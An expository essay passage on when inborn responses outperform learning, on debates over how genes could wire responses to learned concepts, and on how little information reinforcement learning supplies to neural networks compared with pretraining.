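Le's result applies less directly to a newborn animal than the word "innate" suggests, because selection never acted on what the programs could do without their learners. A goat needs its inborn abilities as soon as it stands up, so even if it could learn the same skills within a week, selection would still act on how it behaves on its first day. The result is more relevant to abilities that an animal doesn't need until it has had plenty of time to learn them.

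### Stability, danger and length of life

Whether an inborn response beats learning depends partly on how often the same response is right. Suppose an animal can eat one of two plants each day. Only one is nourishing, and it is the same one in 90% of the places where the animal might be born. An animal born preferring that plant eats well on 90% of days, averaged over all possible birthplaces. A learner that chooses at random for 20 days and correctly from then on loses about ten days' food.

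The learner comes out ahead only if it lives for more than 100 days. If learning takes *k* days and the inborn preference is right in a share *p* of places, the learner needs to live longer than:

k ÷ (2 × (1 − p))

The learner needs 25 days to catch up when the preference is right in 60% of places, and 1,000 days when it's right in 99%. If the preference is always right, the learner never catches up.

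Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler studied this trade-off in *Learning not to learn* (2020), using mathematical analysis and artificial agents. The outer process that shaped the agents gave them either a way to learn or a fixed response, depending on how uncertain the environment was, how complex the task was and how long an agent lived. Fixed responses did best when the environment was stable. But they could also do best when adapting would have been very valuable, if the agent couldn't learn quickly enough to benefit in the time it had left. In the plant example, an animal that lives for 20 days should inherit a preference even if it would be wrong in 40% of places.

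If mistakes are fatal, the inborn preference is much better than learning. When the other plant is deadly, the learner has about one chance in a million of surviving 20 days of random choices, whereas 90% of the animals with the inborn preference are born in places where it keeps them safe. Even a learner that could live much longer would probably die before learning gave it an advantage.

An animal can inherit the usual answer as a starting point and revise it with experience, as Ackley and Littman's animals did with their inherited action networks. This works well for plants that merely fail to nourish. But with a deadly plant or a cliff, the animal may die the first time the inherited answer is wrong, before it can learn from the mistake.

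For goats, these conditions all favour inheriting an avoidance of large drops. Falling is dangerous in every generation, a single mistake can kill, and a kid can reach an edge on its first day. A fall from a small ledge does little harm, though, so selection could favour an inborn avoidance that the goat learns to relax for small drops.

Human babies can leave more to learning. They can't move about on their own for months, adults guard them when they start to, and many of their falls are from no higher than their own height. Their mistakes are therefore much less dangerous than those of a kid on a mountain, and they have years to benefit from what they learn. This may be partly why babies have to relearn their limits in each posture, although the experiments on gaps and slopes didn't test any evolutionary explanation.

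An animal that learns from others, as the laboratory monkeys learned to fear snakes, can learn to avoid a fatal mistake without making it. A goat that sees another goat fall to its death could in principle learn to avoid edges. But it would need to connect the fall with the edge and with its own body, and it would still have to keep away from edges until it had seen a fall.

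## How can inborn machinery respond to things that only learning represents?

A goat's genes can fairly easily connect the sight of a steep drop to an inborn dislike, because the nerves from the eyes grow to much the same places in every goat. But people also dread dying, being cheated and losing their families, and no single look, sound or smell marks any of these. People recognize them with concepts that take years to learn, so it's hard to see how anything inborn could respond to them.

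### Concepts without an address

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't directly wire a response to a learned concept. He assumed that a person's world model is probably in the cortex, and that the cortex's connections probably start out random. If so, the genome can't determine in advance where a learned concept will form or how neurons will encode it. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. But a circuit that detects a thought has to connect to the neurons that represent it. Turner concluded that the genome can't specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. The same would be true of thoughts about family, status or being cheated.

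The problem of information inaccessibility doesn't affect the senses. The retina's output cells are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers a feeling of reward.

Turner drew a parallel with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write a program to count the trees in the AI's world model, because that model doesn't exist yet and the engineer can't say which parts of the network will come to represent trees. The engineer influences everything the AI learns by choosing the training method and data, and genes influence everything a person learns in the same indirect way, but neither influence gives direct access to a particular concept.

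According to Turner, at least one of three conclusions must be true: the genome gets around the problem in a way that AI engineers could copy, it gets around the problem in a way they can't copy, or it has no direct access to the vast majority of interesting concepts. In the third case, simple inborn circuits and learning must together produce most human values and biases. Turner chose the third. He put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's critique of Lorenz.

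The premise that the cortex starts out random is probably too strong, since activity such as retinal waves helps organize the visual system before the eyes open. But an orderly map of the visual field doesn't determine where the cortex will represent "death". Turner thinks his conclusion could hold even if the cortex doesn't learn everything from scratch.

Concepts might still form in predictable positions relative to one another. If edge detectors always form in one visual area and shape detectors in another, the concept of a person might reliably form at some further point. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions very differently, so a circuit connected to the usual place would miss their concept of a person. If such a circuit were an important reason people care about each other, blind people should care less, but they don't.

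This argument is strong against a detector tied to one location, but weaker against inborn access in general. One critic replied that different anatomy needn't change how concepts relate to each other. Another suggested that genes could use examples to pick out a concept. In this critic's deliberately crude illustration, the genome stores a few compressed pictures of trees, and a circuit in the finished brain finds the neuron that responds to them most strongly. Turner accepted that such schemes are possible in theory but expected most to fail in practice.

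### A teacher inside the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, agrees that genes can't specify where a concept will form, and proposes that learning connects the concept to the inborn machinery. He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, can do very little at birth. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn rules that produce reflexes, rewards and other training signals. Adam Marblestone, who suggested in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialized training signals, explains the theory in the magazine Asterisk.

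The steering system needs its own sensory processing, because it has to work before the learning system has learned what a face or a predator is. In mammals, the superior colliculus gives it crude, mostly innate vision that responds to motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors link the steering system to learned concepts. Each one learns to predict one of the steering system's signals, such as the signal to flee. It starts with input from many neurons in the learning system. Connections from neurons that help it predict the signal survive, and the others weaken. Genes have to specify only which signal the circuit predicts, because training finds the neurons that predict it.

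Suppose a goat's steering system makes it freeze at the sight of a drop. A Thought Assessor that predicts freezing might learn to respond to the last bend in the path before a ledge. The goat would then become wary at the bend, even though its genes don't encode anything about bends.

In one of his best-developed examples, Byrnes proposes that babies laugh when inborn circuits detect a little danger in an otherwise safe situation, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts and perceptions come before laughter. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the same circuits can respond to an awkward remark or a joke. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats, but they haven't shown that human humour develops in this way.

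Asterisk also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put many specific rules there and a more uniform learning machine in the cortex, but it doesn't show that Thought Assessors exist. Songbirds provide more direct evidence. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, and some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. An inborn training signal can therefore depend on a memory that differs from bird to bird.

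Crude inborn detectors can also make it possible to learn concepts in stages. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman described a computer model that starts with an inborn detector for events in which one object sets another in motion. The model labels the likely cause of the motion as a hand. Given an inborn face detector as well, it can then learn to tell where people are looking, on the assumption that they tend to look towards hands. Genes would therefore not need to specify what a hand or a gaze looks like.

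In his latest account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes adds that the brainstem may direct attention involuntarily and change how fast other brain areas learn. That could help a Thought Assessor learn from the right moments. He describes the whole proposal as a sketch, and its explanation of feelings such as shame remains largely untested.

### Imprinting

Jacob Cannell, who has long argued that the brain is mostly a general learning machine, thinks evolution has solved this problem many times through what he calls proxy matching. An inborn circuit only has to respond to something that usually accompanies the right concept during a critical period early in life, rather than to the concept itself. The brain can then find the learned circuit that is active at the same time, and that circuit gradually takes over from the inborn one.

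His clearest example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns whom to follow. The inborn proxy is something like "a large thing that moves and stays nearby", which in normal conditions is almost always a parent. The chick learns what its own parent looks like, and later follows only that parent or a very good imitation. If a human or a glider is nearby during the critical period instead, the chick may follow that. This mistake is good evidence that the inborn part is much cruder than the concept of a parent.

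Cannell extends the idea to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy. He argues, for instance, that inborn circuits can recognize signs of emotion in faces and voices, and that these signs help the brain find its learned concept of what another person feels. He also thinks that simple visual circuits can detect cliffs long before a young animal could work out what a fall would do.

Turner replied that imprinting doesn't overcome information inaccessibility, because a moving object is available to the senses from the start. He couldn't think of a plausible sensory proxy for being cheated. This is a serious gap in the more ambitious versions of Cannell's proposal. But the chick example still shows how an inborn response can become attached to a learned concept that the genome never had access to. Much of the dispute depends on whether such a route counts as direct.

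### A repulsive cue becomes attractive

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that Turner's account started too late in evolution. Organisms regulated their bodies, found food and avoided danger long before any had a cortex. Evolution could therefore connect the newer learning machinery to these older control systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. On Kulveit's account, the learned world model develops partly to predict these signals, so its concepts are tied to them from the beginning. For example, imagining an armed attacker produces the bodily effects of fear. Turner expected some of this to be true, but he asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts, and he didn't see how it would explain love for one's family.

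The best evidence that a bodily state can act on something learned comes from an experiment on rats. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), a metal lever slid out of a wall as a sound played. A tube then delivered a pulse of water containing 9% salt, about three times as much as seawater, into the rat's mouth, and the rats reacted with disgust. A second lever with a different sound came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.

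The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of severe salt deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had never been in that state.

The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar water. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They had avoided it on every earlier day, and they hadn't yet tasted strong salt in their new state. They responded to the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them keen on all levers.

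The experimenters gave the rats the salty water again only afterwards. The rats now showed signs of pleasure 40 times as often as on any previous day. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the test.

In separate rats, the experimenters measured Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in neurons. Salt deficiency alone raised Fos in a few of the areas involved in motivation. The salt lever and the deficiency together raised it in more areas and by larger amounts, which fits the idea that the brain combined the cue with the state of the body.

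If the rats had learned only that the lever was bad, they should have kept avoiding it until they had a better experience with it. They must have learned something more specific, such as that the lever meant salt. An inborn salt appetite could then make them want whatever predicted salt. No gene could have contained anything about metal levers, but dedicated receptors on the tongue detect salt, and specific hormones signal the need for it.

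*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains such results with a calculation that combines what an animal has learned about a cue with its bodily state at that moment. Other models get a similar effect from a target level for each substance in the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a measure of how far the body is from its target. Suppose the target is 100 units of salt and a mouthful supplies 10. The mouthful is pleasant when the body has 80 units, because it moves the body closer to the target, but unpleasant at 100 units, because it moves the body away. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* also lets the value of salt change sign with the animal's needs, and like the other two models, it needs very little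 inborn machinery.

The experiment supports both Kulveit and Byrnes. A Thought Assessor that predicted only "good" or "bad" couldn't explain the sudden change, but one that predicted the taste of salt could. The experiment doesn't refute Turner, because a taste is the kind of signal he thinks genes can reach. Nobody has shown that a similar arrangement works for being cheated or losing a friend, which have no taste to predict.

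### A concept known by its neighbours

Genes could also identify a concept by its relations to other concepts, without specifying how any of them looks or sounds. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial networks. The paper begins with a beaver, raised indoors by people since infancy, that built a "dam" from household items. It's hard to see how a fixed circuit from particular cells in the beaver's eyes to particular muscles could have let it use such unfamiliar materials. Such a circuit would also presumably fail if someone rerouted the beaver's optic nerve.

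In their version of the problem, a network has to detect the nonsense word "fnord" in a stream of images, each of which stands for a letter. The network starts with no information about what any letter looks like, and the researchers never label the images with their letters. They also scramble the pixels, in the same way for every image, so the network can't rely on the usual layout of a picture. The images are handwritten letters in one version and photographs in another, with apples for "a", beds for "f" and buses for "n".

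The only inborn knowledge about letters was a fixed 26 × 26 table of how often each letter follows another in English. For example, "h" follows "t" about 14% of the time. The rest of the network was an encoder that started with random weights and turned each image into 26 probabilities, one for each letter.

Training used pairs of neighbouring images. The encoder guessed the letter in the first image, and the table turned that guess into a prediction for the second:

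probability that the second letter is *y* = Σ (probability that the first is *x*) × (how often *y* follows *x*)

The sum runs over all 26 possible first letters. The encoder also guessed the second letter from its image. Training rewarded agreement between the guess and the prediction, and required each prediction to match its own image better than other images. Without that requirement, the encoder could do well by giving the same answer to every image.

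Single-letter frequencies aren't enough for this task. A network can't use them to distinguish "l" from "h", for example, because the two letters are almost equally common. But "h" very often follows "t", so their neighbours differ. The table therefore makes each letter recognizable by how it relates to the others.

The researchers trained on about two million images of letters and tested on new ones. In the test, half of the sequences spelled "fnord":

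| Knowledge supplied | "Fnord" task, handwriting | "Fnord" task, photographs | Single letters, handwriting | Single letters, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of letters | 99.9% | 85.5% | 82.1% | 23.8% |
| Frequencies of single letters | 64.1% | 56.1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Correct labels for training images | not tested | not tested | 82.3% | 33.4% |
| None (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

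The network named handwritten letters about as well as a network of the same design trained on labels. It did equally well with other target words. Across 2,000 of them, including some that never occurred in the training text, it was right 99.1% of the time on handwriting and 83.7% on photographs.

This result weakens Turner's premise that learned concepts must form in unpredictable places. The table fixes the meaning of each of the encoder's 26 outputs before training, which then moves each letter to the output where its neighbours fit. A detector for "fnord" can therefore connect to five known outputs before the network has seen any images.

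However, the method was unreliable, because a single training run usually got stuck on a wrong assignment. Pickett and colleagues therefore trained 64 networks and kept the one that best satisfied the training goal, which a beaver could not do with only one brain. The researchers also knew that there were exactly 26 letters, and they told the detector how often "fnord" would appear in the test.

The table would also grow quickly with the number of concepts. For 30,000 words, it would have 900 million entries, which at seven bits each would need more space than the whole human genome has. A shorter description might capture the important relations, but the experiment doesn't provide one. The experiment shows that inborn knowledge of relations can be enough to find a concept, but there is no evidence yet that animals find concepts this way.

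### Changes at the edges of the mind

If genes can reach inputs and outputs more easily than learned concepts, most inborn specialization should be in inputs and outputs. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments on learning. They argue that the Baldwin effect has mostly changed peripheral processes, such as perception, attention, motivation and movement, and left the central processes of memory and inference alone. They compare the peripheral processes to a computer's scanner and printer, and call the pattern peripheral Baldwinisation.

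Evidence that learning can guide selection in real animals comes from fruit flies. Researchers let female flies discover that one fruit flavour came with bitter quinine and another didn't. The flies then chose which flavour to lay their eggs on, with no quinine present. In the selected lines, the researchers raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had come without quinine. After 45 generations, these flies learned to connect flavours with quinine faster, even flavours that were new to them, while control lines didn't improve. Selection had improved the flies' learning without giving them an inborn aversion to any particular flavour.

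In another experiment, flies evolved for 40 generations with either colour or flavour reliably predicting quinine. Flies from the colour lines came to learn about colours but not flavours, and flies from the flavour lines did the reverse. The experiment can't distinguish whether the flies became better at forming one kind of association, which would be a central change, or just paid more attention to one kind of cue.

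In 1966, John Garcia and colleagues reported that rats readily connect flavours with illness, and lights and sounds with electric shock, but do not readily connect flavours with shock, or lights and sounds with illness. Many psychologists took this as proof of a specialized learning mechanism. According to Heyes and colleagues, later experiments showed that rats can learn all of these combinations but express what they have learned differently. They respond with disgust to any cue that predicts nausea, and they freeze at any cue that predicts pain.

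Inborn machinery may similarly shape fear by directing attention to certain inputs. *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (Sotala, 2020) summarizes the argument that people's inborn attention to snakes makes them more likely to fear snakes, because a nearby snake is likely to have their attention when something frightening happens.

Heyes and colleagues have shown that the old evidence for specialized central processes is weak, but they acknowledge that the rat experiments don't rule out such processes. Their category of peripheral processes includes motivation, so it covers the rats' salt appetite and most of Byrnes's steering system. The disagreement between the two theories is therefore smaller than it first appears.

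Other researchers question whether the division is the right one. *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2020) holds, as its title indicates, that the part that becomes inborn depends on how the animal learns. Sperber, in *Instinct or gadget*, objects to Heyes's assumption that a specialized human skill must be either a biological instinct or a product of culture. Evidence that people acquire a skill from their culture doesn't show that biology contributed nothing specific to it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* considers a related objection, that people's culturally learned ways of handling social norms should have become inborn by now, and calls it plausible but unproven, since children may have learned them from others too easily for selection to make them inborn.

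### The heritability of values

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that theories like Turner's give genes too small a role. Turner's argument is part of what he and his collaborators call shard theory, which holds that people's values grow out of simple inborn rewards as they learn. In *The Heritability of Human Values*, Miller calls this a relatively "Blank Slate" view. He contrasts it with findings from behaviour genetics that genetic differences account for a significant share of the variation in adults' values, and that the family people grew up in accounts for much less than one might expect. In the discussion that followed, Miller pointed to genetic studies of risk tolerance, antisocial behaviour and the tendency to prefer immediate rewards.

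A developer of shard theory replied that he did not dispute these findings. He guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory is about how genes influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

This reply is largely right, because heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes, not a measure of inborn content. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people who have fewer lost one by accident or disease, so the number of legs has low heritability even though legs develop under genetic control. Conversely, a gene that made people slightly less sensitive to pain could make risk tolerance heritable without any circuit having to detect the concept of risk. Genes can also affect people's values indirectly, by affecting which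 surroundings they end up in.

Another critic, commenting on *The Heritability of Human Values*, told Miller that the statistic couldn't support his claim, but had no better measure to offer when Miller asked for one. One suggestion in the debate over Turner's argument was to look for genes with isolated effects. If a gene changed only how people think about seeking power, that would be strong evidence that genes can influence values concept by concept. Risk tolerance and impatience are too broad to show this, since they could depend on general settings of the brain's learning and reward systems.

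### Telling the proposals apart

The proposals are compatible, and different instincts may work in different ways. For any one instinct, though, they imply different effects when an experimenter interferes with development:

| Proposal | Inborn part | What should disrupt the response |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's steering system | Crude senses and reactions that train the learner | Blocking the inborn reaction, even after the animal has learned |
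| Cannell's proxies | A simple detector for use early in life | Misleading the detector in the critical period, but not blocking it later |
| Kulveit's bodily signals | Older systems that regulate the body | Blocking the brain's sense of the body |
| Heyes and colleagues | Attention, perception, motivation and movement | Removing differences in attention or motivation |
| Pickett and colleagues | Knowledge of how concepts relate | Changing those relations, but not the form of the sensory input |

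Byrnes's proposal and Cannell's can both explain why a chick imprints on a human. To test between them, an experimenter could let a chick imprint normally and then disable the inborn detector. On Cannell's account, the learned circuit has taken over from the detector by then, so the chick should keep following its parent. On Byrnes's account, a Thought Assessor keeps adjusting its predictions to the steering system's signals, so the chick's tendency to follow should presumably fade.

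For the fruit flies, Heyes and colleagues recommend varying both the type of cue and the type of outcome. If flies from the colour lines learned quickly about colours whatever the outcome, they probably just pay more attention to colour. If they learned quickly only when a colour predicted quinine, selection more likely changed how they associate colour with quinine.

The most unusual prediction comes from the proposal that genes encode relations. If it is right, instincts that depend on relations should survive even when an animal's visual input is scrambled from birth, provided the animal can still learn to see. The same scrambling should ruin any instinct that depends on a detector wired to particular cells in the retina. If a beaver raised with scrambled vision still built dams, that would be strong evidence that genes can specify a concept without specifying what it looks like.

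## How does training put knowledge into a neural network?

A simulated agent can learn from a fall that would kill a goat, because it can start again. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates this with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, except a step onto the cliff, which earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

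### One fall in a grid

The agent's knowledge is a table with one number for each action in each cell. In Q-learning, a common method, that number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes the action and then makes the best possible moves. After every step, the agent corrects one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next cell − old estimate)

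Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The grid has no discounting, so γ is 1.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent steps up from the start, then right, then down onto the first cliff square. Its estimate for that last move becomes 0.5 × −100, or −50. A second fall lowers it to −75, and over many trips it approaches −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the shortest trip from the start to the goal. Stepping right from the same cell is worth −11, because the goal is ten steps to the right and one down.

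Under Q-learning, the penalty for the fall lowers only the estimate for the move that caused it. When the agent next steps into the cell above the cliff, the rule uses only the best estimate there, which is still 0 because the agent hasn't tried the other moves. The estimates for neighbouring cells therefore barely change. The −1 for each step does spread from cell to cell, and after enough trips this gives the best estimates to the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff.

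A related method called SARSA does spread the penalty for the fall to earlier moves. When it updates the estimate for a move, it uses the estimate for the move the agent actually makes next, instead of the highest estimate in the next cell. If the agent repeats the fatal route, its estimate for stepping into the cell above the cliff drops to about −26. On a third trip, its estimate for the first step up from the start drops to about −14. Lecture slides from Tulane University describe a faster version, in which every move leaves a trace that fades over time, and each error updates the estimates for all recent moves at once. If the traces fade by 10% per step, the first fall lowers the estimate for the fatal move by about 50 points, the move before it by about 45 and the one before that by about 40.

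Sutton and Barto's agent moves at random 10% of the time to keep exploring. A quarter of those moves go down, so an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling from each of the ten cells above the cliff, or about 22% per trip. These falls lower its score by more than 20 points per trip on average, whereas a route along the top of the grid takes only four extra steps.

SARSA's estimates include these accidents, so it learns a longer and safer route. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if every move from the next step on will be perfect, so it learns the edge path and sometimes falls off. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods end up on the edge path. The longer route is better for an agent that will always make occasional mistakes.

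The finished table contains only an estimate for each move, with no description of a cliff. Eleven different moves lead onto the cliff, and the agent learns how bad each one is only by making it, because a fall from one cell doesn't change the estimate for stepping down from the next.

### From one error to billions of weights

A neural network can generalize from one fall because it calculates its estimates from features that many places share. Take a single unit that estimates the reward for stepping forward. It has three inputs, which are 1 for a visible drop, 0.5 for a moderate wind and 0 for the absence of rain. All its weights are 0, so it estimates a reward of 0. Then the agent steps forward, falls and gets −100. Gradient descent changes each weight by:

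learning rate × error × input

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for the drop changes by −10, the weight for wind by −5, and the weight for rain not at all. The unit will now give a lower estimate at every visible drop, including ones the agent has never encountered. It will also give a lower estimate whenever the wind blows, although the wind did not contribute to the fall. Later experience of safe, windy places can correct this.

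Most units in a large network don't produce its output directly, so their errors have to be calculated from the errors of the units they feed. Backpropagation, the usual method, multiplies each of those errors by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and scales the total by how sensitive the unit was to its input at that moment. The rule above then gives the change in each of the unit's own weights. Repeating this layer by layer turns one error at the output into a separate change to almost every weight. Billions of changes don't add billions of separate pieces of information about the world, though, because the inputs and connections that determined them were already in the network.

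A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, the model's error is measured at every token. If the text says "The sky is blue" and the model gave "blue" a probability of 10% after "The sky is", training raises the score for "blue" and lowers the score for every other token in proportion to its probability. Text conveys knowledge explicitly, so a model can learn that cliffs are dangerous from a sentence about a climber's death.

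Reinforcement learning usually happens in post-training, the later and shorter training that shapes a model's behaviour. In each attempt, called an episode, the model writes a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, and gets one reward at the end. The most common methods for language models are policy gradients, which make every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely.

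The size of the change depends on the advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A blunder in a successful answer therefore becomes more likely too, unless it is common enough in the failures to cancel the increase.

### Bits per token and per episode

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company, sets an upper limit on what a model can learn from one such episode. The update is the product of the advantage and the direction of change that would make the attempt more likely. That direction depends only on the model and its attempt, so one could calculate it without knowing what earns a reward. Only the advantage carries information about that. In symbols, the limit is:

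information in the update about what earns reward ≤ H(advantage)

Here *H* is the entropy, the average number of bits gained by learning a value. If the advantage can take *B* different values, its entropy is at most log2(*B*), however large the network is. For a pass-or-fail reward, the limit is about one bit per episode.

Thinking Machines makes this claim only for reinforcement learning that uses a policy gradient and a single reward at the end of the episode. An agent that also learned to predict its observations, and so built a world model, could learn much more from the same episode. The limit applies only to information about the reward. What an agent observes can affect its updates too. An agent exploring a mountain sees where the paths lead, whereas a model solving a maths problem without tools sees only its own writing.

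Most episodes carry less than one bit. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. A success then carries log2(100), or 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in 100 attempts. A failure carries just 0.0145 bits, because it was almost certain. The average is:

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

The model therefore needs about 12 attempts to get one bit. If it never succeeds, it gets nothing at all.

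The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this with training that supplies the right answer:

| Chance that the model is right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

A model that starts near the bottom of the table would learn quickly from text and hardly at all from rewards. Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a model trained only by rewards would spend most of its training at success rates where rewards carry little information.

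The gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning is wider when measured per token instead of per episode. Toby Ord makes this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can supply at most about 16 bits early in pretraining, and Ord estimates that it supplies about 3 bits for most of training. An episode of reinforcement learning on a hard maths problem takes 10,000 tokens or more, so it supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. A long software task might take a million tokens and still end in a single pass or fail.

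The 3-bit figure is rough. Ord checks it against the storage in GPT-4's weights, at about 30 bits per weight, but Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per weight. Thinking Machines also estimates the typical surprise at about 1 bit per token. The difference from reinforcement learning is still enormous.

Natural selection, which also works from outcome signals, gained only a fraction of a bit per generation at the cliff.

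### How small the change can be

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small set of numbers should be able to hold the change it makes to a network. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest add-on has 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

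Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the training supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training only the smallest add-on, which had about 3 million weights, worked as well as training every weight in the model. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce written answers, small add-ons did worse than training every weight when the dataset was too large for them.

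In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further by training only 13 numbers. They froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and generated random patterns of change, limited to the directions in which each weight matrix already had its strongest effects. The 13 numbers, shared across the network's layers, set how strongly to apply these patterns. The numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, in total.

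The researchers trained and tested the model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

208 bits are very unlikely to hold the rules of arithmetic and the meanings of the words in the problems, so the model must have had nearly all of this in its frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have changed only the model's style, for instance by making it write longer answers, which tends to help with maths. An update this short also can't store the answers to 7,500 training problems. The same technique can shrink the update to a single number, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*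 (2026) uses it to calculate guarantees about performance on new problems.

The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain, though, because Morris and colleagues elsewhere list the untrained model at 88.2%, a figure from earlier work that would leave a gain of only about three points. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six maths tests, most of them harder, from 40% to 50%, and training all the weights raised it to 55%, but the 40% and 55% figures also come from the earlier work. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would have left less to learn.

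*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also changes fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning does. But the amount of information in a change depends on the length of its shortest description, not on the number of weights changed. Morris's 13 numbers, for example, can alter weights throughout the network.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge?

Patel thinks the low bit count explains why reinforcement learning seems to bring out only what pretraining supplied. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no signal, so it has to be fairly good at a task before rewards can improve it. He acknowledges that the Go-playing program AlphaGo learned a famous move that was new to people. But AlphaGo trained against itself, an equal opponent, so its chance of winning stayed near 50%, the rate at which each game provides the most information.

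Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow abilities. Earlier systems became far better than people at Go or a single video game, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so progress on one test tended to come with progress elsewhere. Ord expects such broad progress to become less common as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. He also warns that his figures are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that many of the bits in internet text are worthless.

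In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that such counts make the wrong prediction. Reinforcement learning can improve a language model noticeably in as few as ten updates. In practice, it works better than fine-tuning the model on the text of its own successful answers, even though fine-tuning provides more bits because every token gives a signal. Millidge thinks this is because most of the bits in text concern the exact wording, which matters little to success, while the few bits in a reward all concern the task. He still thinks so few bits can't teach a model language from scratch, so reinforcement learning works only when a strong model needs a small change.

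This fits the 13-number experiment, in which supervised fine-tuning did worse although it had much more information. Morris and colleagues give a similar explanation. The explanation accounts for the speed of reinforcement learning, but leaves open whether the small change can amount to a new ability.

Researchers usually test that by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Its pass@*k* is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt, but that the original models caught up and did better when given many attempts. The original models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, so on this evidence training made the models more reliable without extending what they could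 do.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared the original model's top-ranked token at each point in an answer with that of a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two differed at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain. Where they differed, the original model ranked the trained model's token second on average, and almost always in its top five.

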